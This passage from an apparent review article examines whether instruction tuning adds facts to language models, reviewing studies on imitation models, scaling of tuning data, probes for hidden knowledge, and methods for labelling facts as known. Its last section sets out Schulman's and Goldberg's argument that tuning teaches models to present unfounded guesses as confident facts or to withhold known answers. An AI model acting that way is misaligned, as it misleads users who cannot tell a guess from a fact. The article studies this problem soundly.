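ChatGPT scored 31%. Tuning on the broad mix had brought the models much closer to ChatGPT's style. Before tuning, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After tuning on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%. When ChatGPT was sampled a second time, it wrote a list again in 83% of those cases. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the best imitation model answered a technical question about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

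Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, so a chatty reply can fail because of its wording. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between the conversational data and the benchmark, so the fall from 17% to 10% does not prove that the model lost facts. The rise to 22% is not proof of new facts either, because a set of 6,000 questions probably covers few of the facts in the test but gives a model practice in answering short factual questions. Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a light way of training a model to extract its own knowledge, which fits both results.

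The comparison also weakens LIMA as evidence about facts. Both studies relied on crowd workers' preferences, and in this one the workers often preferred answers from a model whose factual accuracy had fallen.

### More data and better skills

The claim that tuning needs little data does not hold for every task. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples. They tested math, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

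$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply performance by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. Each further gain of that size would take ten times the data again, but more examples kept helping throughout the range tested.

The kind of data also mattered. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked math problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the math version solved 46.5%. They then asked GPT-4o which responses to these problems were better, using the prompt from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the math version in 0.24%, even though the math version solved more problems.

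To test whether the math gains came only from better formatting, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to 7,500.

A model that makes fewer reasoning errors may have gained a skill, or it may have become better at using one it already had. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the part of tuning that only restyles output. The last step in a language model turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token:

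$$l = W f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the state that the earlier layers compute from the text $x$, and $W$ is the matrix that converts that state into next-token scores. Chen and colleagues took a Llama 2 base model, froze everything in $f$, and trained only an addition to $W$ so that the model's next-token probabilities resembled those of Llama 2 Chat. The resulting hybrid can score words differently but cannot combine information from the text in new ways. They count any improvement over the base model as superficial.

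| Test | Base | Hybrid | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across the two sizes, the hybrid recovered 58% of the improvement in math and 78% on TruthfulQA, which scores answers for being both true and informative. It removed toxic and unsafe responses as completely as the chat model did. The TruthfulQA result matters for factual claims because the hybrid achieved most of the gain without changing the layers that build up the model's internal state.

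On a math problem about a bakery, the hybrid set out the steps neatly and got the three amounts right, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The two answers differ in one digit, which Lin and colleagues would count as a single token position.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the remainder involves reasoning and integrating context. This conclusion depends on treating the output matrix as the limit of what counts as superficial. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that limit. Laubrock trained simple classifiers to read information from the internal states of six open base models and their tuned versions, then compared the classifiers' outputs with the models' own answers.

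In one of his tests, models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Milan is not in France". In every model, the classifiers could detect almost perfectly whether negated statements were true. Several base models still answered badly, and tuning corrected their answers. The information was already in the models before tuning, but the correction depended on changes to weights in the middle layers, not just to the output matrix.

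When Laubrock asked the models whether a human or an AI had written a German text, however, tuning on average made their answers less sensitive to the difference, although the classifiers could still detect it. Tuning can therefore make a judgment better or worse by changing how the model uses information it already represents.

Whether tuning adds few skills depends partly on what counts as adding a skill. When a model's score on math problems rises from 14.7% to 46.5%, a user would reasonably say that it has learned something, but a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the ability was latent in the base model. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared the tokens of reasoning and non-reasoning models and concluded that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work on chat had suggested. None of these results shows that tuning adds many facts, because a model can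 get better at math without learning any.

### Can tuning add facts after all?

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested new facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, which they give as the knowledge cutoff of Llama 3 8B, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. One direct question was "Which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?" The matching two-step question asked for the artist's father, so the model had to recall Miley Cyrus and then name Billy Ray Cyrus.

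They compared the base model with a copy first tuned for two-step reasoning on questions without newer facts. Each model then received the events either through tuning or in the prompt.

| Model and source of the new facts | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, none | 8% | 12% |
| Base, tuning | 65% | 37% |
| Base, prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Reasoning-tuned, none | 32% | 27% |
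| Reasoning-tuned, tuning | 81% | 55% |
| Reasoning-tuned, prompt | 86% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model both learn new facts and use them, but the evidence that it helps a model learn facts from later tuning is weak. After tuning on the events, the reasoning-tuned model scored higher than the base model on direct questions (81% against 65%) and two-step questions (55% against 37%), but it was already ahead before it received any new facts. Tuning on the events added fewer points for the reasoning-tuned model than for the base model on direct questions (49 against 57). On two-step questions it added 28 points against 25, a difference of three questions.

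The evidence that tuning helps a model use facts is stronger when the facts are in the prompt. In that setting, the reasoning-tuned model gained 44 points on two-step questions, twice the base model's gain. This supports teaching models to work with supplied facts, as retrieval systems require.

The models had practiced the direct questions in training, as in Pletenev and colleagues' test, so the two-step questions are a better measure. The base model's score on these rose from 12% to 37%, which suggests that it could use some of the new facts in another context, so tuning can add facts when developers intend it to. Invented details about the events were still a major source of errors, though less so in the reasoning-tuned model.

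Evidence from inside the network suggests that ordinary tuning makes only small changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for where a model stores facts such as which country a city is in. The method swaps internal states between a true statement and a false one, then checks which swaps change whether the model judges the statement true. The important locations were almost the same in Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version. This fits the claim that tuning adds few facts, but the method only maps locations, and tuning could add or remove a few hundred facts without changing the map much.

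Tuning can also affect how many stored facts a model produces, even if it adds none. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a competition in which a model has to list every correct answer for a given subject and relation, without retrieval or fine-tuning. Their base model scored 0.684 when it completed text after a few examples, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface. The two conditions differ in weights and prompt format, but they attribute the loss to the weights. Controlled experiments have also found that the choice of tuning examples changes how well a model uses the facts it has stored.

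Even if tuning adds few facts, as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis implies, a tuned model could still make errors on facts it learned in pretraining and so answer fewer factual questions correctly than its base model did.

### The hypothesis as a program length

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format", which are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a quantity, the length of a computer program.

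They start with a task $T$, which consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function $S$. For grade-school math, the inputs are problems written in words, the outputs are answers, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average result on inputs $x$ from the distribution:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

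The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to handle English, plan a solution and calculate. But suppose the program can also use the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, free of charge. It then needs to supply only what the model lacks or has to be told, and $P_\theta$ stands for a program with this access:

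$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information that the model contains about the task. A model is adaptable to a task within a budget of $b$ bits if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model can reach a high $\delta$ with a small $b$ on many complex tasks of practical interest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a cutoff for "high" or "small".

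No procedure can compute the shortest program exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers built three kinds of program, which contained either a prompt with examples, a compressed set of training examples for tuning the model, or the weights of a trained adapter. The length includes the Python script and the prompt, data or weights it contains, but not standard software libraries. The pretrained model compressed the prompts and training examples, so text it predicted well took few bits.

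The experiments covered SmolLM3 3B and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The main experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, which for Olmo 3 comes before instruction data is added in midtraining. Without any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems in GSM8K. Adapting the larger Olmo 3 model with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised its score to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The best instruction-following scores required slightly over 10 million bits.

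Some gains required much longer programs. On math, SmolLM3 kept improving until the programs reached around 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. This helps reconcile the short programs with the power laws of Raghavendra and colleagues. A few hundred bytes can take a model most of the way to its best score, but the last few points need far more information. Both results fit the new definition, because the complexity depends on the target score.

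In reply to Chen and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also write that they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to changes in the output matrix. Changing only that matrix produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so it was a poor test of how little information a task needs.

Running the same search on models at different stages helps separate the contributions of pretraining and later training. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model never got beyond 1.1% on math. The pretrained model reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits. After instruction tuning and the later stages, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further improvement. This suggests that pretraining makes high performance possible and later training makes it easy to reach. However, the later training of both model families included the training data for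 GSM8K and for the instruction-following test. Two further tasks were meant to separate out this effect.

The measurements address two of the three claims. Short programs worked, which shows that some tasks need little adaptation data. The results also suggest that much of the skill was already in the pretrained model, because 545 bytes could not contain a method for solving math problems from scratch. But the estimates are only upper limits, and nobody could measure $C(T_\delta)$ without a model, so the total information in the pretrained weights is unknown.

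The definition is less useful for facts. None of the main tasks was closed-book question answering, and a short program can contain a lot of facts. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' test included 4,170 birthplace questions that the base model always got wrong. A program could include a table of those names and birthplaces. At a generous 100 bits per entry, the table would need 417,000 bits, about a third of the size of the image file. With this program the model would answer all of the questions correctly, and the adaptation would look superficial by length alone, even though it consisted entirely of facts that the model had lacked.

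A small tuning set can still contain many facts that the base model did not learn in pretraining. Finding out whether the set teaches format or facts requires checking its claims against what the base model had already learned.

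## How to tell what a base model knows

Researchers can't read a list of facts from a model's weights, so they measure the knowledge gap by questioning the base model and judging its answers. One answer is weak evidence, because a base model may give the same person's birthplace as "Vienna" after one prompt and "Steyr" after another. Whether it counts as knowing the birthplace depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must be right. The main tests set very different requirements, so the same fact can count as known under one test and unknown under another.

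### Sampling short answers

Gekhman and colleagues sort facts with a procedure called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Because a base model continues text, they put each question after four examples of the same kind, such as other birthplace questions with their answers. The choice of examples affects the model's answer, so they use ten random sets of four.

For each set, they collect one greedy answer, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls the randomness, with $T = 0$ for greedy answers and $T = 0.5$ for sampled ones. Across the 10 sets, this gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, which are the 170 attempts used to calculate the birthplace figures for PaLM 2-S.

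$P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$ is the share of model $M$'s answers to question $q$ at temperature $T$ that match the correct answer $a$. Its values for greedy answers ($P_{T=0}$) and sampled answers ($P_{T>0}$) determine the category.

| Category | Definition | Example and correct answer | Answers from PaLM 2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_{T=0} = 1$ | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: always Ernest Holmes |
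| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_{T=0} < 1$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, sometimes Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_{T=0} = 0$ and $P_{T>0} > 0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, sometimes journalist |
| Unknown | $P_{T=0} = 0$ and $P_{T>0} = 0$ | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Never Hubbard County |

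The first three categories together make up the known facts.

Suppose we ask a base model the invented question about Oberlehner's birthplace, to which the correct answer is "Steyr". Seven of its ten greedy answers are "Vienna" and three are "Salzburg", so $P_{T=0} = 0/10$. Its 160 sampled answers are "Vienna" 97 times, "Salzburg" 45 times and "Linz" 18 times, so $P_{T>0} = 0/160$ and the fact is Unknown. A single "Steyr" among the samples would have made the fact WeaklyKnown, which counts as known.

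That standard is generous, because a model can meet it by luck. If the model is guessing among Austrian towns and outputs "Steyr" on 1% of sampled attempts, the chance of at least one hit in 160 is $1 - 0.99^{160}$, or about 80%. Lucky guesses are even more likely when there are few plausible answers, which may partly explain why so few of the questions about countries were classified as Unknown.

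The scoring can also reject correct answers, because an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. A model that always replied "Steyr, Austria" would fail all 170 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were correct at a different level of detail.

To check the labels, they tested tuned models on Unknown test questions whose answers were not in the tuning data. No model got more than 3.2% right. Using fewer than ten sets of examples made the label less reliable.

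They also compared SliCK with P(True), a score Kadavath and colleagues devised in 2022 so that a model could evaluate its own answers. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, which the model must label "True" or "False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". Gekhman and colleagues always proposed the correct answer and treated a low score as a sign that the model did not know the fact.

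When SliCK and P(True) labeled the same share of test questions unknown, a tuned model correctly answered far more of the questions P(True) had labeled unknown than of those SliCK had. Gekhman and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. It also somewhat favors SliCK, because they judged the labels by whether a model could later produce the answer, which is what SliCK tests. P(True) tests whether a model can recognize a correct answer.

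### Checking claims in long answers

SliCK needs a question with one short answer, but a typical response in a tuning set is several paragraphs long and contains many claims, some of them very obscure. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found a response in LIMA that cites "Klämbt, 2009" for a statement about how glial cells migrate in the brain. Few models are likely to have learned that reference in pretraining.

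To find such claims, Wu and colleagues use claim-conditioned probability, or CCP. They run the base model over the written response and look at its most probable tokens at each position within a claim. A second model judges whether each alternative would keep the meaning of the original, contradict it, or change the subject. Alternatives that change the subject drop out:

$$\text{CCP}(x_t) = \frac{\text{total probability of tokens that keep the meaning}}{\text{total probability of tokens that keep or contradict it}}$$

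The uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of these values over its tokens.

Suppose the response contains "Oberlehner was born in Steyr". After "born in", the base model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.40, "Salzburg" 0.20, "1841" 0.15 and "Steyr" 0.05. We exclude "1841" because a year would not contradict the birthplace. Including it would mix uncertainty about whether a date or a place comes next with uncertainty about the place itself. The value for "Steyr" is therefore $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.20)$, or about 0.08. If the values for the other tokens are close to 1, the claim has an uncertainty of about 0.92.

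CCP takes little compute because the base model doesn't have to generate any answers, but the score depends on the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues give an arithmetic example in which a response mistakenly writes $a = 3$ instead of 4, then correctly adds 1 to get $b = 4$. The second step may look certain only because the first is already in the text. Similarly, once a response has mentioned Steyr, a later claim that Oberlehner grew up in Upper Austria is easy to predict, even for a model that had never connected him with the region.

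Becker and colleagues avoid this by testing each claim outside its response. GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each of them twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. If $e_j$ is the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim and $d_j$ the number that contradict it, the base model knows the claim when

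$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2$$

At least two questions must therefore yield an entailing answer, in case one question gives the answer away. Up to two may yield a contradicting answer, because vague questions can have several correct answers.

One response in Open Assistant 1 includes the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about the claim asked for both the city and the year. Seven of Qwen3-4B-Base's ten answers entailed the claim, and every question had at least one such answer, so the claim easily passed the first condition. The other three answers named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin, each in reply to a different question. Three questions therefore had a contradicting answer, one more than the rule allows, so the claim was classified as unknown.

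This label is hard to defend, because nine of the ten answers gave the right year, and the year was all the claim added to the rest of the response. An almost identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed even though only four answers entailed it, because the other six were merely unrelated.

Other labels are more convincing. When asked what share of the universe's matter is dark matter, the model answered 27% all ten times. The correct figure, given in the response, is 85%, while 27% is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The model had evidently not learned the correct figure.

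Cases like the one about Warsaw are a minority. Of the 8,199 claims that the rule labeled unknown, 4.8% had at least six entailing answers out of ten. More worryingly, 19.2% had no contradicting answer, so the model just hadn't confirmed the claim often enough. In one such case, the model described "language models" when the claim was about *large* language models.

The procedure is also expensive. Calls to GPT-5 mini for about 3,500 responses, including rewriting them, cost $44. At that rate, processing a tuning set of 2.1 million examples would cost roughly $27,000.

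### How large the gap comes out

Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions from EntityQuestions, a set built from the public database Wikidata. They report that 36% were Unknown to PaLM 2-S, although their counts for the 81,700 training questions come to 34%. The Unknown share ranged from about 5% for questions about which country a place is in to 54% for questions about where a person was educated.

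These figures depend on counting a fact as known if at least one of 170 answers was correct. Requiring at least one correct greedy answer would add the WeaklyKnown facts, another 17%, to the unknown share and raise it to 53%. Requiring all ten greedy answers to be correct would raise it to 76%.

Becker and colleagues' figure for Qwen3-4B-Base, 20.6% of the knowledge-dependent claims in Open Assistant 1, depends just as much on the rule. They applied several versions of the rule to the same answers.

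| Questions that must yield an entailing answer | Questions that may yield a contradicting answer | Claims labeled unknown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | Any number | 15.3% |
| At least 1 | At most 2 | 16.8% |
| At least 2 | At most 2 (the standard rule) | 20.6% |
| At least 2 | None | 37.7% |
| At least 3, with both answers entailing | At most 2 | 46.4% |

The 36% and 20.6% figures come from different models and different material, so they don't show that Qwen3-4B-Base knows more than PaLM 2-S, or that real tuning data contains fewer unknown facts than a trivia set. EntityQuestions consists of facts about named people, places and works, many of them obscure. The claims from Open Assistant 1 include general knowledge, such as how to do something or what form a haiku takes, which appears in many of the documents a base model is trained on.

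The tests differ even more. If a model names the right birthplace on one sampled attempt in 20 and a wrong one on the other 19, SliCK would almost certainly label the fact known, because the chance of no correct answer in 160 samples is about 0.03%. The consistent-recall rule would almost certainly label it unknown, because nearly every question would produce an answer that contradicts it. Wu and colleagues' cutoff for CCP treats the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset as unfamiliar. That share is 25% for any base model, so it can't be used to estimate the gap.

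### Answers a model recognizes but never gives

A more basic problem with all of these estimates is that a model may have stored a fact it fails to produce. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could memorize biographies and still be unable to answer questions about them. If that also happens with real models and real facts, some facts labeled unknown are in the weights.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions, so the results apply only indirectly to base models. The test set had about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added one generated by greedy decoding, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

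They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs that combine a correct answer $a$ with an incorrect one $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some way of scoring answers. The knowledge for question $q$ is the share of pairs in the right order:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

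The researchers compared external scores with an internal score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or P(True). The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on other questions, so the probe could not have learned the test answers from its training data.

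The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows the difference. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidates received these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
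| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would output "BMW" about three times out of four, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked both correct answers first.

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, which again suggests that models can recognize answers they are unlikely to give.

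For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. A sampling test would classify these facts as unknown, even with six times as many attempts as in SliCK. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate although the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. So the model had information that identified the right answer for roughly an eighth to a sixth of the facts that looked unknown.

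Some of these cases may be luck, since a probe with no information would sometimes rank the correct answer first, especially when the model had made few wrong guesses. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than producing it, so a fact can pass this test even when the link between the name and the answer is weak. Luck alone would not explain why the probe did better in all 12 comparisons.

### Storage and recall in larger models

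In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for stored facts without access to a model's internal state, so they could include commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used an automated pipeline to write ten questions about each. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with "thinking", the intermediate text that a model can write before it answers, and eight times without it.

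One study tested whether a model had stored, or encoded, a fact by showing it the beginning of the Wikipedia article containing the fact, typically about 100 words, and stopping just before the fact. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question instead. The study counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's answers, given without thinking, were correct on at least one of these two tasks.

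A fact counted as known only if the model could answer four questions without the article, each correctly more than half of the time. Two questions were direct, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The combinations give five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
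|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking.

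The main problem with rare facts, which came from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, was recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of them, compared with 99.5% of popular facts, which came from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

The difference between recognizing and producing an answer also appears with reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. But when the models could choose from several answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

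The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks with helpful context, but counts as known only if it succeeds on all four questions without that context. A model that reliably said where Oasis first played but could not name the band from the venue would not count as knowing the fact, although most people would say it did. The article text may also help a model guess, even though the pipeline was designed to exclude guessable facts.

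The smaller models in the comparison are more relevant to the base models in most tuning studies. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. The Calderon team's conclusion that recall is now the main bottleneck therefore applies to the largest models and to facts from Wikipedia, which developers have good reason to include in pretraining. A four-billion-parameter model tuned on volunteers' answers probably lacks many of the facts it seems to lack.

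### Recall through reasoning

Thinking helped even though the questions required no multi-step reasoning. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that the models were not mainly working out or guessing the answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was also larger for rare facts (20.1 points) than for popular ones (11.3 points), as one would expect if thinking mainly helps where direct recall is weak.

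*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that reasoning let models recall correct answers to simple factual questions that they effectively could not recall without it. Calderon and colleagues summarize the explanation as two mechanisms. The extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, and the related facts it writes down prime it to recall the one it needs.

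Priming has a risk because a model can invent the related facts. *Thinking to Recall* reports that invented facts in the reasoning made a false final answer more likely, and that favoring reasoning without them improved accuracy.

How much a model recalls also depends on how it has learned to reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. By default, the models did not reason in the way that worked best for recall, and reinforcement learning could improve how they reasoned. A base model that answers immediately may therefore fail to recall a fact that a later version can recall because it has learned to search its memory.

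### What "unknown" means

A fact is labeled unknown when the base model fails to produce it under a particular test. Some of these facts are missing from the weights, while others are stored but the model needs a different question, more context or more computation to produce them. The label therefore tends to overstate how many facts the model has failed to store. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, especially in SliCK, by making facts the model hasn't stored look known. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out.

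A set of facts labeled unknown can mix completely new facts with ones the model has stored but can't produce. This matters for experiments that train models on such sets. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed, but further training on people it had rarely seen didn't cause this collapse. Stored facts that the model can't produce may behave more like facts about the rarely seen people. If so, the training set would contain some fairly harmless examples, and the experiment would understate the harm from completely new facts.

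It still makes sense to define the label by what a model can produce, because the tuning loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the written answer. Gemma gives "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero, so tuning on that answer would push the model hard toward something it would not have produced, regardless of what the probe can detect inside it. It is an open question whether hidden knowledge would make such an example less harmful. Answering it would require sorting unknown facts by whether a probe can detect them, then tuning on each group separately.

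The same uncertainty applies to errors on known facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) explicitly count such an error as a hallucination whether tuning erased the fact or the model still encodes it but no longer produces it.

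## Why imitating a better-informed writer teaches a model to guess

When a tuning set gives "Steyr" as Oberlehner's birthplace and the base model doesn't know it, training can lower the loss by teaching the model the birthplace or by teaching it to answer questions of this kind with a confidently stated town. According to an argument that dates from at least 2021, models learn to answer confidently and then do the same for other questions whose answers they don't know.

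Papers on tuning often credit the argument to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who presented it in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. Goldberg (2023) wrote it out in more detail the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The argument explains errors on unknown facts much better than errors on known ones.

### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from a difference in information. The volunteer who writes "Steyr" knows the birthplace and the model may not, but the loss rewards matching the response either way. Let $h$ stand for what the writer knows and the model lacks, in this case the birthplace. The writer's response $r$ to a prompt $P$ depends on $h$. Since the model has no access to $h$, the best it can do is average over the possibilities:

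$$p(r \mid P) = \sum_h p(h \mid P)\, p(r \mid P, h)$$

Drawing a response from this average is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, weighted by the probability the model gives it, and then replying as a writer who knew that value would. If the model gives Vienna 60%, Salzburg 30% and Linz 10%, it will state "Oberlehner was born in Vienna" six times out of ten. It won't add "I'm not sure", because the writers it imitates knew the answer.

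Over many such questions, the towns that get 60% might be right 60% of the time, but the user sees only one town in a plain sentence and can't tell from it whether the answer is a guess or a fact. A developer could in principle avoid this by putting everything the writer knew into the prompt, but nobody can list all of that. The problem can also arise when no facts are missing. A writer who is good at mental arithmetic will state a result without showing any steps, and a model that is worse at arithmetic learns to do the same.

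Finally, the habit carries over to new questions. Goldberg distinguishes two cases. If the model knows the answer, tuning strengthens the link between questions and stored facts, as intended. If it doesn't, it may just memorize that one answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn something more general. The only general lesson in such examples is to produce a plausible answer without a basis for it, which is why Goldberg says that supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

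Schulman's example was the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", with the answer "Solo". The Decoder reported that in his talk he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and tuning as learning a function that reads answers from the graph. The function learns to look up "Solo" if it is in the graph, and to output an answer anyway if it isn't. Both Schulman and Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model itself produces.

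Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One was that tuning changes the weights, so it can add "Solo" to the stored facts. That is true, and Pletenev and colleagues' adapters learned nearly all of 3,000 new answers. But knowing "Solo" doesn't help the model answer a question about another obscure film, so tuning could also be teaching it to guess.

The other objection was that supervised tuning made models hallucinate less than the base model in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. But that comparison covered tasks such as summarizing, where hallucinating means stating something the supplied text doesn't contain. Goldberg explicitly limits the argument to questions a model has to answer from memory.

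### Withholding what the model knows

Conversely, if a writer answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, training on that answer teaches the model to say "I don't know" too. The Decoder reports that Schulman also warned of models learning to withhold information.

Human writers probably cause this less often than they cause guessing, since a volunteer who doesn't know an answer can usually skip the question. It is more of a concern when the responses come from a commercial assistant, which has learned different facts than the base model has. Goldberg points out that the base model then learns to make up answers when only the assistant had learned the facts, and may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but the assistant couldn't. Schulman predicted that small models tuned on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca-style models, would hallucinate more.

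### A worked example

Suppose a tuning set contains 100 questions about the year in which some church was built. The writer gives a year for 95 of them and writes "I don't know" for the other five. The base model knows 60 of the years. To keep the example simple, assume that:

- the five churches that the writer couldn't date are among the 40 that the model can't date;
- tuning doesn't teach the model any new years;
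- the model can't memorize which individual questions had "I don't know" as the response.

Consider first a model that can't tell which years it knows. It has to use the same probability $p$ of starting with "I don't know" for every question, and the part of the loss that depends on this choice is

$$L(p) = -5 \log p - 95 \log(1 - p)$$

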